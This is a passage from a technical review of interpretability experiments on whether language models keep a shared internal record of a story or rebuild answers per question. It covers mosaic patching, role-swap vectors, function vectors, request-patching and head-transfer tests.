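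It is less certain that the directions are specific to the writing phase. In one comparison, removing directions estimated from the end of the prompt had no effect (an average change of +0.2 points), while removing those estimated during writing had an average effect of −19.5 points. But in another comparison, which removed more directions, accuracy on the commonsense questions fell from 55.6 to 23.8 per cent without the writing-phase directions and to 20.4 per cent without the end-of-prompt directions. Shao and colleagues don't reconcile the two results.

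They then took the questions that the model answered correctly before the removal but incorrectly after it, and put the missing component back from the original run. This restored all the multiple-choice answers at every layer they tested. That result was guaranteed, because putting the component back exactly reverses the removal.

In the more useful test, the experimenters patched in the component from a different question. On a set of algebra problems with five options each, a component from another problem or even another task restored about as many answers as the problem's own. In one run on 42 problems, with the same patching method, a component from another task restored 78.6 per cent of the answers and the problem's own restored 73.8 per cent. If the component held the answer or the quantities in the problem, one from a different question would have pushed the model towards a wrong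 option. At layer 10, then, the tasks share something the model needs in order to answer at all, and it contains little about the particular question.

The result was different deeper in the network, at layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. There, the problem's own component restored every answer, but a component from another problem restored only 24.6 per cent, close to the 20 per cent expected if the model gave the donor problem's option. The same subspace may therefore support general processing at one depth and carry problem-specific content at another.

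Other tests are consistent with this account of the shared component at layer 10. In Llama-2, probes on the component identified digits very well, and equation symbols and words that mark steps in an argument fairly well. Removing it in only the first, middle or last third of a written solution lowered accuracy each time, so it does more than choose the final letter.

These results aren't evidence for or against the weak null. Shao and colleagues recorded and edited states only after the model had processed the whole prompt, including the question, and they didn't ask several questions about the same text.

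### Two questions about the same facts

Shu (2026), in *Shared Relations, Specific Choices*, comes closer to the coin story. The prompts give two facts, such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue", and ask about one of the two people. Shu varied three things independently in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B: Lina's colour (a = +1 or −1), Niko's colour (b = +1 or −1) and which of them the question named (r = +1 or −1). One can then split the model's state at a token in the question into eight parts:

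h = μ + aA + bB + rR + ab·I_AB + ar·I_AR + br·I_BR + abr·I_ABR

The product ab is +1 when the two people have the same colour and −1 when they don't. So I_AB is the part of the state that marks "same" or "different" in the same way whoever the question is about, while I_ABR is the part of that marking that reverses when the question changes. Shu measured the first part's share of the two:

‖I_AB‖² / (‖I_AB‖² + ‖I_ABR‖²)

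In the middle layers this share was 94 per cent in GPT-2, 87 per cent in Qwen and 82 per cent in Llama. These figures cover only the same-or-different signal, which doesn't identify who has which colour. They don't measure how much of the model's state, or of its information about colours, the two questions have in common. If the signals under the two questions were equally strong but pointed in unrelated directions, the share would still be 50 per cent, not zero.

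After removing the same-or-different signal, Shu also fitted one 16-dimensional subspace to the effect of the first person's colour and another to the effect of the second person's. Their overlap was 58 per cent in GPT-2, 59 in Qwen and 33 in Llama. Both subspaces come from one task with the question held fixed, so these figures measure overlap between two facts, not between tasks or questions. How far they exceed chance depends on the baseline. Random subspaces of this size would overlap by 2 per cent or less, but subspaces fitted to the natural variation of the activations overlapped by 10 to 15 per cent.

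Another experiment gave each person both a colour and a shape, and the question was about only one of these attributes. The signal for an attribute was equally strong whether or not the question was about it. In Qwen, for instance, it made up 59 per cent of the measured variation in both cases. This is modest evidence that some content doesn't depend on the question, since a model that worked out only what the question required would not need to compare the colours when asked about a shape.

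The vectors Shu measured differ between the two questions. Under the causal mask, they can differ only at or after the token that names the person, so this result is not evidence of a state formed beforehand. The model may compare the colours afresh each time, as part of a routine it runs whatever the question.

The signal does affect the answer. Shu removed it and then put back a direction estimated from prompts with other names. In all three models, this brought the output closer to its original value than a random direction or the reversed direction did. But in Qwen, the same vector at the same strength helped the model choose the right person's colour in one kind of prompt and hindered it in another that used different colour words as answers.

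Shu's explanation is that an edit identical for both questions cannot by itself favour one person over the other, so any effect on the choice comes from later layers being more sensitive to the edit in some conditions than in others. This signal is therefore not portable in Qwen, even though it is largely the same for both questions.

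## Editing the stored context and asking several questions

Shu and Shao and colleagues measured states that form only after the model receives the question. A more direct test for a record formed before the question is to edit the states stored for the context, hold them fixed, and ask several questions. If the model has a shared record, one edit should change every answer that depends on the edited entry and leave the others unchanged.

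An experimenter who edits the state at an early word also needs to hold the later story states at their recorded values. Otherwise, the model computes those later states partly from the edited one, which is close to giving it a different story. When the later states are fixed, a change in the answers must come from what the question tokens retrieve from the edited state.

### Mosaic experiments

The most extensive test of this kind comes from Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*. They call it a mosaic experiment, and it has three steps:

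1. Run the model on two or more contexts and record its states at every token of each context, in every layer.
2. Combine the recordings into a mosaic, for instance by taking every token's states from the first context except one, whose states come from the second.
3. Run the model on a prompt that ends in a question, overwrite the states at the context's positions with the mosaic, and let the model compute everything else normally.

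In some experiments, they recombined the stored keys and values instead. They used 14 relational settings and 11 open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Each context states two relations among three people or things. The settings cover family trees, orderings (such as age, height or rank in a company), signed interactions (such as one gene activating or repressing another) and equivalence (such as equal variables). They repeated each experiment 50 times with new names.

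Models with more than about ten billion parameters could usually answer questions about relations that the context implies but doesn't state. They could still do this when random three-letter strings replaced the familiar names.

### Eve in Beth's place

The main example uses two contexts. The control is *Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol.* The donor is *Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona.* The mosaic consists of the control's states, with those at the first "Beth" replaced by the donor's states at the first "Eve".

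Qin and colleagues compared two hypotheses about what those states contain. Under *attribute tagging*, the model stores a relation as a property of one of the people in it. Eve's states would contain something like "has mother Daisy", so the model should name Daisy as her mother even in the new context. Under *identity-structure binding*, the states combine a name with a role in a structure that contains no names. Eve's states would mark her as having the role that Beth has in the control, so the model should name Alice as her mother.

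When asked who Eve's mother was, Gemma-3-27B answered Alice, and the probability of Daisy hardly rose. This counts against attribute tagging, but it is also what we would expect if the edit had merely changed a word, since a model that reads "Alice has daughter Eve. Beth has daughter Carol." would name Alice too. The inverse and two-step questions separate these explanations:

| Question | If the edit only changed a word | If Eve takes Beth's role | Gemma-3-27B's answer |
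|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Eve's mother? | Alice | Alice | Alice |
| Who is Eve's daughter? | unknown | Carol | Carol |
| Who is Carol's grandmother? | unknown | Alice | Alice |
| Who is Alice's granddaughter? | unknown | Carol | Carol |

The second row is the most informative. No sentence in either context connects Eve with Carol, so the model can connect them only if Eve's states carry the same role marker as the states at the second "Beth". One edit, made before any question, therefore changes several answers in a way the wording can't explain. A result like this conflicts with the weak null.

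The two-step questions provide less evidence because the states at the second "Beth" and at "Carol" come unedited from a context in which Carol was Alice's granddaughter, and they might already contain that relation. When asked about Alice's daughter or Carol's mother, the model split its probability between Beth and Eve, as one would expect if both names now had the same role.

Qin and colleagues tested whether the role marker is simply a position in the text, meaning that the model stores only an ordered list of words and interprets it once a question arrives. That would be a pure form of reconstruction. They first exchanged the states of "Alice" and "Beth", so that each name received the positional signal that the architecture supplies at the other's place. In case the states contain a position code of their own, they then inserted blank tokens before the context, which let them record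 "Alice" at the position where "Beth" normally stands and vice versa. If the model relied on positions, it should have reversed the first relation, but neither change affected its answers much.

The marker could still be quite simple. Neither control changes the order in which the model first processes the names, so the marker might only mean "the second person mentioned". The stored context would then resemble the original sentences with numbers attached to the people, such as "1 has daughter 2" and "2 has daughter 3". Recognising that both sentences are about the same person goes only a little beyond their separate wording.

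### Exchanging roles without exchanging names

If a name and a role combine by addition, the state a(n, s) of a person with name n and role s should be approximately

a(n, s) ≈ φ_name(n) + φ_role(s)

The difference between two states of the same person in different roles should then contain no name at all. To obtain it, Qin and colleagues recorded Daisy once as the grandmother and once as the granddaughter of the same family:

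δ = a(Daisy, granddaughter) − a(Daisy, grandmother)

They added this *role-swap vector* to Alice's states in the control and subtracted it from Carol's. The model then answered as if Carol were the grandmother and Alice the granddaughter.

This is better evidence for a shared state than the Eve mosaic, because the edit doesn't insert another person's name. The vectors also work across contexts to some degree, since one from Daisy's family has the predicted effect in Alice's, although both contexts use the same template. The result held in most models and settings. The exceptions were some of the orderings, including those about which place is east, north or ahead of another. Qin and colleagues suspect that the tokens after each name hold copies of the role information, which the edit leaves in place. The test can't show anything about equivalence, because swapping the first and last of three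 equal variables changes no answer.

Training on varied data may be enough to produce such role codes. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small models from scratch to complete sequences by following an example with the pattern ABA or ABB. They edited the state at the example's last token by subtracting the average state for one role and adding the average for the other. This edit almost never switched the answer to the one the other pattern requires in models trained on 200 different examples, but it always did in models trained on 100,000 or more. The share of switched answers also fell from 98 per cent to almost zero when each token in the training data appeared in only one role. A network without attention developed the same kind of code. These models learned only to complete sequences, so a role code can develop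 without a model having to answer several kinds of question. Finding one therefore doesn't by itself show that several questions use it.

### Relations combined in advance or on demand

A model with shared roles and links could derive "Carol is Alice's granddaughter" in two ways. Under *retrospective composition*, it stores only the two stated relations, like edges in a graph, and follows the path between them when a question requires it. Under *prospective composition*, it combines relations as it processes the text and gives each person a location in the whole family, as a walker might keep track of the direction home by updating it at every turn.

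To separate the two, Qin and colleagues used contexts that differ only in their first relation:

- Control: *Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol.*
- Donor: *Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol.*

Carol is Alice's granddaughter in the control and her sister in the donor. The mosaic uses the control's states up to the second "Beth" and the donor's states for "has daughter Carol". If the donor's states contain only the link between Beth and Carol, the model should still answer that Carol is Alice's granddaughter. If they contain Carol's place in the whole family, it should answer that she is Alice's sister.

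The answers generally matched the control, so the model had apparently not stored the two-step relation in a form it later used. Results were similar in most settings and models. This favours reconstruction, at least for conclusions that depend on more than one sentence.

There were exceptions, mostly in family trees. Qin and colleagues exchanged the two contexts, putting states from the family with two daughters into the one where Beth was Alice's mother, and reported results for four questions. Two answers followed the donor and a third followed the control, although all three came from the same stored states. The edit disrupted the answer to the fourth question, about the single link between Beth and Carol, even though both contexts state that link in identical words.

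Prospective composition better explains the disrupted fourth answer, because Carol's location in one family would conflict with Beth's location in the other. Another explanation is that the transferred states include a copy of the first link, which the model sometimes uses when it composes the relations, but this doesn't readily explain the disruption.

Llama-3.1-70B was an exception even with the original arrangement. In plots of its activations, the states at the second relation word ("daughter") depended on both relations, while those at "Carol" depended mainly on the latest one. So larger models may do some composition in advance, but it is unclear why they use the result for some questions and not for others. Occasional shifts in the orderings are hard to interpret because the models often fail to answer "unknown" when the context does not settle a comparison.

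### False memories that work in one direction

Qin and colleagues also studied how the model uses the question to retrieve a name or role from the key-value memory. To name Beth's mother, the model would have to look up Beth's role by her name, follow the link to her mother's role, and then use that role to look up the name "Alice". The keys must therefore contain names for the first lookup to work, and the values must contain them for the last lookup to return one.

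They tested this order by replacing some of the keys and values with averages over 100 contexts with other names, which removes information about the particular people. The model still answered well when the original names remained only in the keys of the first half of the layers and the values of the second half, but failed when they remained only in the early values and late keys. For the Qwen models, the dividing line had to be two thirds of the way through the network.

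They then removed names from more and more of the remaining keys and values, starting with those estimated to matter least. Gemma-3-27B's performance did not decline noticeably until only about 200 keys and values, roughly 1 per cent of the total, still contained names. For yes-or-no questions, the share they kept ranged from 0.73 per cent for neural circuits to 11.42 per cent for gene networks. These sets are sufficient but not necessary, because at some stages of the removal the discarded keys and values could also support the answers on their own.

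After identifying the important values, Qin and colleagues replaced those at "Alice" with the corresponding values from "Daisy". The model then named Daisy as Beth's mother but still named Beth as Alice's daughter, so its answers contradicted each other.

If the model retrieved "Alice is Beth's mother" as a single entry, the edit would have changed both answers, so the model evidently doesn't retrieve it that way. The model uses the edited values when the answer is Alice's name, but when a question starts from Alice, it uses the keys, which the edit didn't change. By the same reasoning, the edit should also make Daisy the answer to "Who is Carol's grandmother?". A transfer matrix for these questions would therefore have blocks that depend on the direction of retrieval rather than on the fact.

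For yes-or-no questions, however, the reduced memory kept names in 143 keys and only 16 values, presumably because the question already contains both names and the model can compare their roles without retrieving a name. After an edit to the selected keys at "Alice", Gemma-3-27B answered yes to both "Is Beth's mother Daisy?" and "Is Daisy's daughter Beth?". An experimenter who used only yes-or-no questions would have missed that answers in the two directions can disagree. Similar edits worked in other settings, except in some orderings. Qin and colleagues again attribute these exceptions to redundant copies.

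### Smaller models

These experiments are less informative about smaller models. The model itself has to interpret the mosaic, so a strange answer may mean only that the model can't do the task. Qin and colleagues explain Llama-3.1-8B's odd results in the Eve experiment this way, as well as some of Gemma-3-27B's results on gene networks. Models that could do the task showed broadly the same pattern at every size. The experiments therefore provide no good evidence that small models store relations differently, but they don't rule it out.

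### Why the result is mixed

The evidence favours a shared state for roles and single links. The models use the same role markers to answer questions about a person's mother, daughter and granddaughter, and editing the markers changes the answers as the shared-state account predicts. Reconstruction better explains how the models reach conclusions, because they mostly combine links only when the question requires it.

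In the coin story, a model organised this way would have the same marker for the coin in the first and fourth sentences, and links from the coin to the drawer and to the tin. It could use the marker and links to answer all three questions. But it would still have to work out separately for each question that the tin holds two things and that the coin and the ring are together.

The family trees leave out the hardest part of the coin story, however, because no later sentence in them changes an earlier fact. A model could store every stated link correctly and still not store the coin's current location anywhere.

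They also involve only three people. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that models combine several ways of retrieving paired items from a context, and that the balance between them depends mainly on the number of pairs, not the length of the text. The internal states for different pairs also become harder to tell apart as the number of pairs grows. Role markers that are clear in a family of three may therefore be much less clear in a list of twenty.

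### When a swap takes effect

In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) studied what happens when a later sentence does change the facts. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The model is then told to swap the items in Boxes R and S, and asked which item Box R contains. The right answer is the sock.

They compared two accounts, both of which assume that a box and its item share an internal label, or *binding ID*. Under a *global state update*, the model revises the whole arrangement as soon as it has processed the swap. Under *retrieval-conditioned rebinding*, it keeps the original pairs and applies the swap only when it looks up an answer. If the boxes have labels 0, 1 and 2 and the swap exchanges 0 and 1, the lookup follows the rule

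ρ(0) = 1, ρ(1) = 0, ρ(2) = 2

A question about Box R starts from label 0. The rule changes this to 1, and the model retrieves the sock, which has label 1, from its original place in the text.

To find out when the change takes effect, Oh and Demberg patched in activations from a prompt with a different arrangement, either at the full stop after the swap or at the colon where the answer begins. They then asked about each of the three boxes. Patching the full stop mainly affected the answer about the box referred to (Box R in the example), while patching the colon had a stronger and more consistent effect across all the boxes. The pattern was the same with five boxes and an additional swap.

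The strong effect at the colon doesn't favor either account, because the colon comes after the question. The weak effect at the full stop is more informative. A swap changes the contents of two boxes, so a completed update stored at the full stop should have changed the answers for both. The full stop seems to contain information about the swap instead of the new arrangement. But the test covers only this one token, so it would miss a new arrangement spread over several tokens, and the box study by Tang and colleagues could miss one too.

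Oh and Demberg partly close this gap with another experiment, in which they patched different tokens of the prompt to trace how information about the sock reaches the answer. In Gemma-2-9B, this information moved directly from the word "sock" in the original description to the end of the prompt, in the later layers. If the model had stored a revised entry "Box R contains the sock", one would expect the information to pass through the tokens that name the box after the swap. Those tokens instead mattered for information about which boxes the swap involved.

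Oh and Demberg then looked for the attention heads responsible. They kept only 38 of Gemma-2-9B's 672 heads and replaced the output of the others with averages. This circuit chose the right item in 89 per cent of cases, compared with 100 per cent for the full model and 34 per cent for random sets of heads of the same size. Circuits in the other models also recovered much of the original performance:

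| Model | Heads kept | Circuit | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 38 of 672 | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83 of 768 | 91% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42 of 672 | 71% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 84% | 99% |

The attention pattern of one group of heads appears to select the position from which the model retrieves an item, rather than the item itself. Oh and Demberg replaced the attention pattern of these heads in Gemma-2-9B with the pattern from a prompt that required the other item's position. The score of the item at that position in the original prompt rose by 6.79. When the other prompt contained different items but required the same position, the score of its new item rose by only 0.26.

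They also tested whether these heads find the address by matching labels. Changing the label in the heads' query at the colon moved their strongest attention to the other pair in 47 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for a random change of the same size. Changing the labels in the keys as well, so that query and keys matched again, reduced the figure to 12 per cent. In the two Llama models, by contrast, changing the keys had most of the effect, and changing the query as well didn't cancel it. So the models may use different mechanisms for the same strategy, and an edit designed for one family may not work in another.

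The model thus seems to compute the updated state mostly when it reads the question, and only for the box being asked about. Before then, it has stored the original pairs and a trace of the swap. An experimenter who looked for Box R's new contents at that point might find no entry to edit, even though editing the original pair would change the answer. The evidence is limited to this kind of case, since the main tests use a single swap and all the questions have the same form.

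### What the swap sentence leaves behind

The stored states could still contain more than the model uses. *Written as a Record, Read as an Address* (Wu and Shomali, 2026) examined this by letting a model process a description of several boxes and a swap, then hiding everything except the states stored for the swap sentence. A sentence such as "Swap the contents of Box F and Box B" names no item, so any information about the contents must have entered its states while the model was processing the text.

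Three unmodified models named the item in a box at most 6 per cent of the time. Wu and Shomali then trained a small add-on that changed only how the question and answer tokens read the stored states, not the states themselves. With it, the models named the right item in 75 to 100 per cent of cases. Training the add-on with the description visible left accuracy at 25 per cent or below once the description was hidden. The contents of the boxes could therefore be recovered from the swap sentence, although the models normally made almost no use of them.

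The unmodified model does use the sentence's states as an address. In one experiment, a program sets b to 18 and c to 20, and its last line is a = b + 1, so the correct value of a is 19. Wu and Shomali replaced the states of the last line with those from a program whose last line was a = c + 1. Llama-3.1-8B then gave the value of c + 1, here 21, in 64.2 per cent of such cases, compared with 0.8 per cent without the replacement. When they hid the line that sets c to 20, the model never gave this answer. The transferred states had directed the model to the value of c in its own program, and it added one to that value.

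They also moved the states of a swap line between programs with different values. If those states stored the result of the swap, the result should have moved with them. Instead, the unmodified model applied the swap to the values visible in the new program in 82.0 per cent of its answers and gave the old program's result in 1.3 per cent. This is direct evidence that the model computes the result on demand, and the test doesn't depend on finding the right direction in the activations.

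In additions such as a = b + 1, even the hidden content that the trained add-on recovered was the value of b before the addition, not the finished result. The add-on recovered it from the states at the token "b", mainly in layers 12 to 15 of 32. It may also do some computation of its own instead of only reading a stored value. It was trained on numbers from 10 to 25, and its accuracy on numbers from 30 to 45 was 3 to 17 per cent.

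The unused value doesn't count as a shared mediator, because the unmodified model doesn't answer from it. *Slot Machines* (2026) describes a similar case with lists of people and their traits. The states at a single token also contain information about earlier people. This information would be enough to answer questions such as "Who's the tall person in the list?", but models don't use it to answer them.

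## Moving task states from one prompt to another

Editing the stored context shows whether several questions depend on one state. A shared mediator must also be portable, which researchers test by moving a state from one prompt to another. Most move a *task state*, which represents what the model has to do with its input (give the opposite, name the capital) rather than facts about a situation. They usually take it from the last token of the prompt, after the question, so a successful move isn't evidence against the weak null. It does show what kind of content a model holds in a form that works in other prompts.

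### Task vectors and function vectors

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. After "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", a capable model will write "dirty". In 2023, two groups found that a single vector can stand in for the examples. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), by Hendel, Geva and Globerson, introduced the simpler method:

1. Give the model several examples of a task, followed by a dummy input.
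2. Record the residual stream at the last token, in one of the middle layers.
3. Give the model a new input without examples, and overwrite the state at the last token of this prompt, in the same layer, with the recorded one.

The dummy input keeps the answer to the new input out of the vector. If the vector represents the task, the model should now perform that task on the new input. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successfully formed only if the model performs nearly as well with it as with the examples, and better than with the input alone.

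Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a similar vector from attention heads. They averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for the same task. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average. The heads that did most to restore the right answer across all tasks form a set A. The function vector for task t is the sum of their average outputs:

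v_t = Σ_{h ∈ A} ā_h(t)

In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, A contains 10 of 448 heads. Todd and colleagues added v_t to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, counting only inputs that the model answered correctly when it had ten proper examples:

| Prompt | GPT-J | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Input without examples | 5.5% | 8.2% |
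| The same, with the function vector | 57.5% | 83.8% |
| Examples with shuffled answers | 39.1% | 52.3% |
| The same, with the function vector | 90.8% | 96.5% |

The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J's continuations of "When I think of the word *x*, it usually means" included the opposite of x 0.3 per cent of the time without the vector and 67.7 per cent of the time with it.

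A model can therefore hold a state that keeps its causal effect in a new context. But averaging over prompts with different inputs leaves almost nothing of any single answer. When Todd and colleagues applied the model's last step to the vector for naming capitals, the top words included Moscow, Bangkok and Paris, so the vector represents the kind of answer and not the capital of any given country. Function vectors also hold more than a list of likely words. When the team built a vector to match the antonym vector's top 100 words, it scored 4.8 per cent, compared with 48.2 per cent for the original. Function vectors have little effect when added in late layers, which suggests that they trigger a computation that later layers must carry out. They are therefore compatible with reconstruction, like the signal from the lexical task heads.

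Some function vectors can be combined. Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J a list of countries and wanted the capital of the last one. They computed

v(last, capital) = v(last, copy) + v(first, capital) − v(first, copy)

and this sum produced the right capital in 60 per cent of cases. A vector extracted from examples of the task itself managed 15 per cent, and ten examples in the prompt managed 32. The same recipe produced the opposite of the last word in only 7 per cent of cases. Where it works, the model apparently represents the choice of an item separately from what it does with the item, so different tasks could share either part.

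It is less clear how abstract these states are. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. If so, the vector may carry much information about how the prompt presents the task.

### Causal heads and invariant heads

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this with seven relations, such as antonym and plural, in four Llama and Qwen models. They presented each relation as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. In Llama-3.1-70B, vectors for different relations had a mean cosine similarity of 0.90 when they came from the same type of question.

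They then looked for heads whose output depends on the relation and not on the format. For each head, they computed how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts in a set of 1,050. They correlated these similarities with a table that has a 1 where two prompts share a relation and a 0 elsewhere. They summed the outputs of the heads with the highest correlations and called the result a *concept vector*.

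These heads were mostly different from the ones with causal effects. In all four models, the top five heads by each criterion did not overlap, and the top 20 shared at most four. The separation is weaker further down the lists, so a head can have both properties to some degree. In Llama-3.1-8B, 28 heads were in the top 100 by both criteria, whereas two random sets of 100 heads would share about 10.

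Patching within one format might favour heads specific to that format, so Opiełka and colleagues also patched activations from one format into another in Llama-3.1-70B. Between one and four of the resulting top five heads belonged to the function-vector set, and none belonged to the concept-vector set. This check provides little evidence about multiple-choice targets, where no head raised the probability of the right answer by more than 0.02. With open questions in English as the target, the best head raised it by up to 0.41.

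The practical difference shows in prompts that demonstrate two tasks. One prompt gave three examples of opposites, then two of translation into French, and ended with "salty". Llama-3.1-70B preferred a French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2 per cent. Opiełka and colleagues added vectors for the antonym task from each format. The table shows which words gained most, in percentage points:

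| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open questions, French | the French word beginnings "su" +31 and "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The concept vector had much the same effect whichever prompts it came from, while the function vector also carried over the format of its source prompts. But concept vectors did almost nothing in prompts without examples, so they could only strengthen a task that the prompt already demonstrated. Opiełka and colleagues suggest either that the invariant heads recognise the task and the causal heads execute it, or that the invariant heads are only a backup.

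A shared mediator would need both properties in one state, but the states here that came closest to having one property largely lacked the other. The search may have missed some candidates, such as a head that represents a single relation in every format, because it favoured heads that encode all seven relations at once.

### One prompt's request and another prompt's facts

The prompts in *Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2025) are closer to the coin story than the earlier ones because they include a situation to ask about. The paper uses 15 sets of retrieval tasks and 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt consists of a context C, such as a short story, and a request R, such as a question about the city in the story. The right answer is R(C).

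Suppose that the first prompt asks for the city in one story, and the second asks for the main character in a story about Bob in Paris. Variengien and Winsor ran the second prompt and replaced the residual stream at its last token with the one from the first prompt, at one layer at a time. On question answering in Pythia-2.8b, the result depended on the layer:

| Layer of the replacement | Answer | In the example |
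|---|---|---|
| Before 13 | R₂(C₂) | Bob |
| 15 to 16 | R₁(C₂) | Paris |
| After 27 | R₁(C₁) | the city in the first story |

An early replacement changes nothing, presumably because the request has not yet reached the last token. A late replacement copies the first prompt's finished answer. A replacement in between makes the model answer the first prompt's request from the second prompt's context, as accurately as it answers ordinary prompts. Variengien and Winsor call this *request-patching*. In 98 of the 106 model-task combinations they studied, it gave the expected answer at least 70 per cent of its normal probability. It also worked when one prompt put the question before the story and the other put it after, so the state represents what the question asks for and not just its wording or position.

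At these layers, the last token holds the request but apparently no facts from the first story that could compete with those in the second. The model retrieves the facts later, from the stored vectors of the context. This counts against the view that the model first gathers the whole situation at the last token and then selects from it. It doesn't decide between the two accounts, because the later layers could either find a finished entry in the stored context or work out the answer from traces of the words. The tasks also leave little to compute in advance, since they ask for single words, most of which the model can copy from the context.

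Variengien and Winsor checked whether the patched model behaves naturally. They wrote a third prompt that combines the second context with the first request, and compared the later components of Pythia-2.8b on this prompt with the same components in the patched run. Their direct effects and attention patterns differed by less than 12 per cent. But even for the same form of request, superficial details of the input can change which components retrieve the answer. One group of heads contributed to naming the city only when it had a particular name, such as Cusco.

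Request-patching can also override an instruction that competes with the question. Variengien and Winsor inserted distracting text into stories, which reduced Pythia-12b's accuracy to 15.5 per cent. When they replaced the state at the last token with one from a prompt without the distraction, accuracy rose to 97.5 per cent.

### Task states that form just before use

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found that an experimenter can't extract the task state at every token after a model identifies the task, as they could if the model simply maintained that state. They gave Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters up to 32 examples of a task. Every example had the same markers: `Q` and `:` before the input, then a new line, `A` and `:` before the answer. They extracted a task vector at each marker and inserted it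 at the same marker in a prompt without examples.

For most tasks, only the colon right before the answer produced a vector that worked, while vectors from the other markers had almost no effect, with some exceptions. Yet at every marker, a linear probe identified with almost perfect accuracy which of 14 tasks the model was doing, and it remained accurate on nine tasks that use the same vocabulary. For the simpler tasks, even a probe that Li and colleagues trained only on the other markers identified the task perfectly at the final colon. Information about the task thus persists in a similar form throughout the examples, but the state that can make the model perform the task usually appears only when the model is about to answer.

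When Li and colleagues took the state at the first colon, before the input, and inserted it at the second colon, it partly restored some tasks. Some of the transferable content may therefore already exist at the first colon, even though the model does not normally use it from there.

Task vectors also tend to support only the next answer when a task has independent parts. In one task, the model had to turn "upper, Greece, artists" into "lower, Athens, artistes", which requires an opposite, a capital and a French translation. In such tasks, the vector from the final colon supported only the first answer. The state for each later part seems to form at the comma before it. When Li and colleagues took states from the commas in prompts with examples and inserted them at the matching commas in another prompt, the next answer was right in 20 to 46 per cent of cases, depending on the model. When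 they inserted the state from the colon instead, it was right in less than 1 per cent. Even with the comma states, the answers after the next one were almost never right. In some tasks that apply one operation to a whole list, a single vector did support the full answer.

Two of the 14 simple tasks transferred poorly in Gemma 3. Both involve counting, for instance how many of three words are colours. The models got better at them with more examples, but even after 32 examples the vector recovered less than half of the accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that these tasks require the model to track intermediate results, and that in complex tasks it spreads the necessary state over several tokens or layers. The question of how many things are in the tin also requires counting, so an experimenter who moved one vector at a time might find no portable state even if the model used one that was spread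 in this way.

The evidence on tasks therefore suggests reconstruction, in which the model forms the effective state when it is needed and a new one for the next part. It doesn't show how the model handles facts about a situation, which the model could still store in advance and retrieve once the task state is ready.

### Four kinds of evidence about a head

Studies often assign a role to a component because disabling it does damage, a probe can read the relevant information from it, and restoring it repairs the damage. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, asked whether components that pass these tests also carry something portable. The study covers three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral) and five families of prompts: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Quirke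 arranges the evidence as a ladder with four rungs:

| Rung | Test | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Set the head's output to zero | The behaviour depends on the head |
| Decodability | Train a simple classifier on the head's output | Information about the task is readable there |
| Same-prompt repair | Disable the head, then restore its original output at some tokens only | At which tokens the model needs the head |
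| Cross-prompt transfer | Move the head's output into a prompt that asks for a different computation | The head carries the computation in a portable form |

For the first rung, Quirke ranked heads by how much more they damaged one family of prompts than any other, and kept the top five for each model and family. With factual questions as a sixth family, this gave 18 sets, 13 of them cleanly selective. Classifiers on the selected heads passed the second rung easily, identifying a prompt's family with 76 to 93 per cent accuracy, but random heads from the same layers separated the families at least as well.

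The fourth rung needs the most care. Suppose the source prompt asks what time it is two hours after five, and the target prompt asks what time it is two hours before five. If a head carries "addition", moving its output into the target should make "seven" more likely. But "seven" could also become more likely for other reasons, so Quirke used four matched controls:

- *Same computation*: the source asks for the same operation as the target but differs on the surface. If this has as much effect, the effect is not specific to the operation.
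- *Same answer*: the two prompts have the same answer but require different operations. A similar effect here suggests that the head carries something linked to the answer.
- *Same prompt*: the target receives its own original activation, which should change nothing.
- *Matched random*: the target receives a random change of the same size.

Quirke also required the model's preferred answer to change, since a patch can shift probabilities without transferring a computation.

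### The clock-time case

Clock times in Qwen looked like a promising case. Disabling the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, which divides its probability by e^1.875, or about 6.5. For every other family, the drop was at most 0.486 nats, a factor of 1.6.

The leading head of the five is in the first layer. Restoring its output at the prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage from disabling it, while restoring it at the answer tokens repaired only 6%. The model therefore needs this head while it processes the prompt, when we would expect it to select an operation.

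Quirke then moved this head's output from an addition prompt into a matched subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the source's answer rose by 1.209 nats, which makes it about 3.4 times as likely. In a control where the source prompt required the same computation as the target, it rose by 1.338 nats, a factor of 3.8. Other candidate answers also became more likely, including impossible ones. Quirke concludes that the patch moves broad context from the source prompt rather than the operation.

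This is unsurprising because the head is in the first layer, where it receives only the vectors for individual tokens. Its output is a weighted mixture of information about single tokens, so moving that output at every position of the prompt is a little like moving some of the words.

Heads in later layers did no better:

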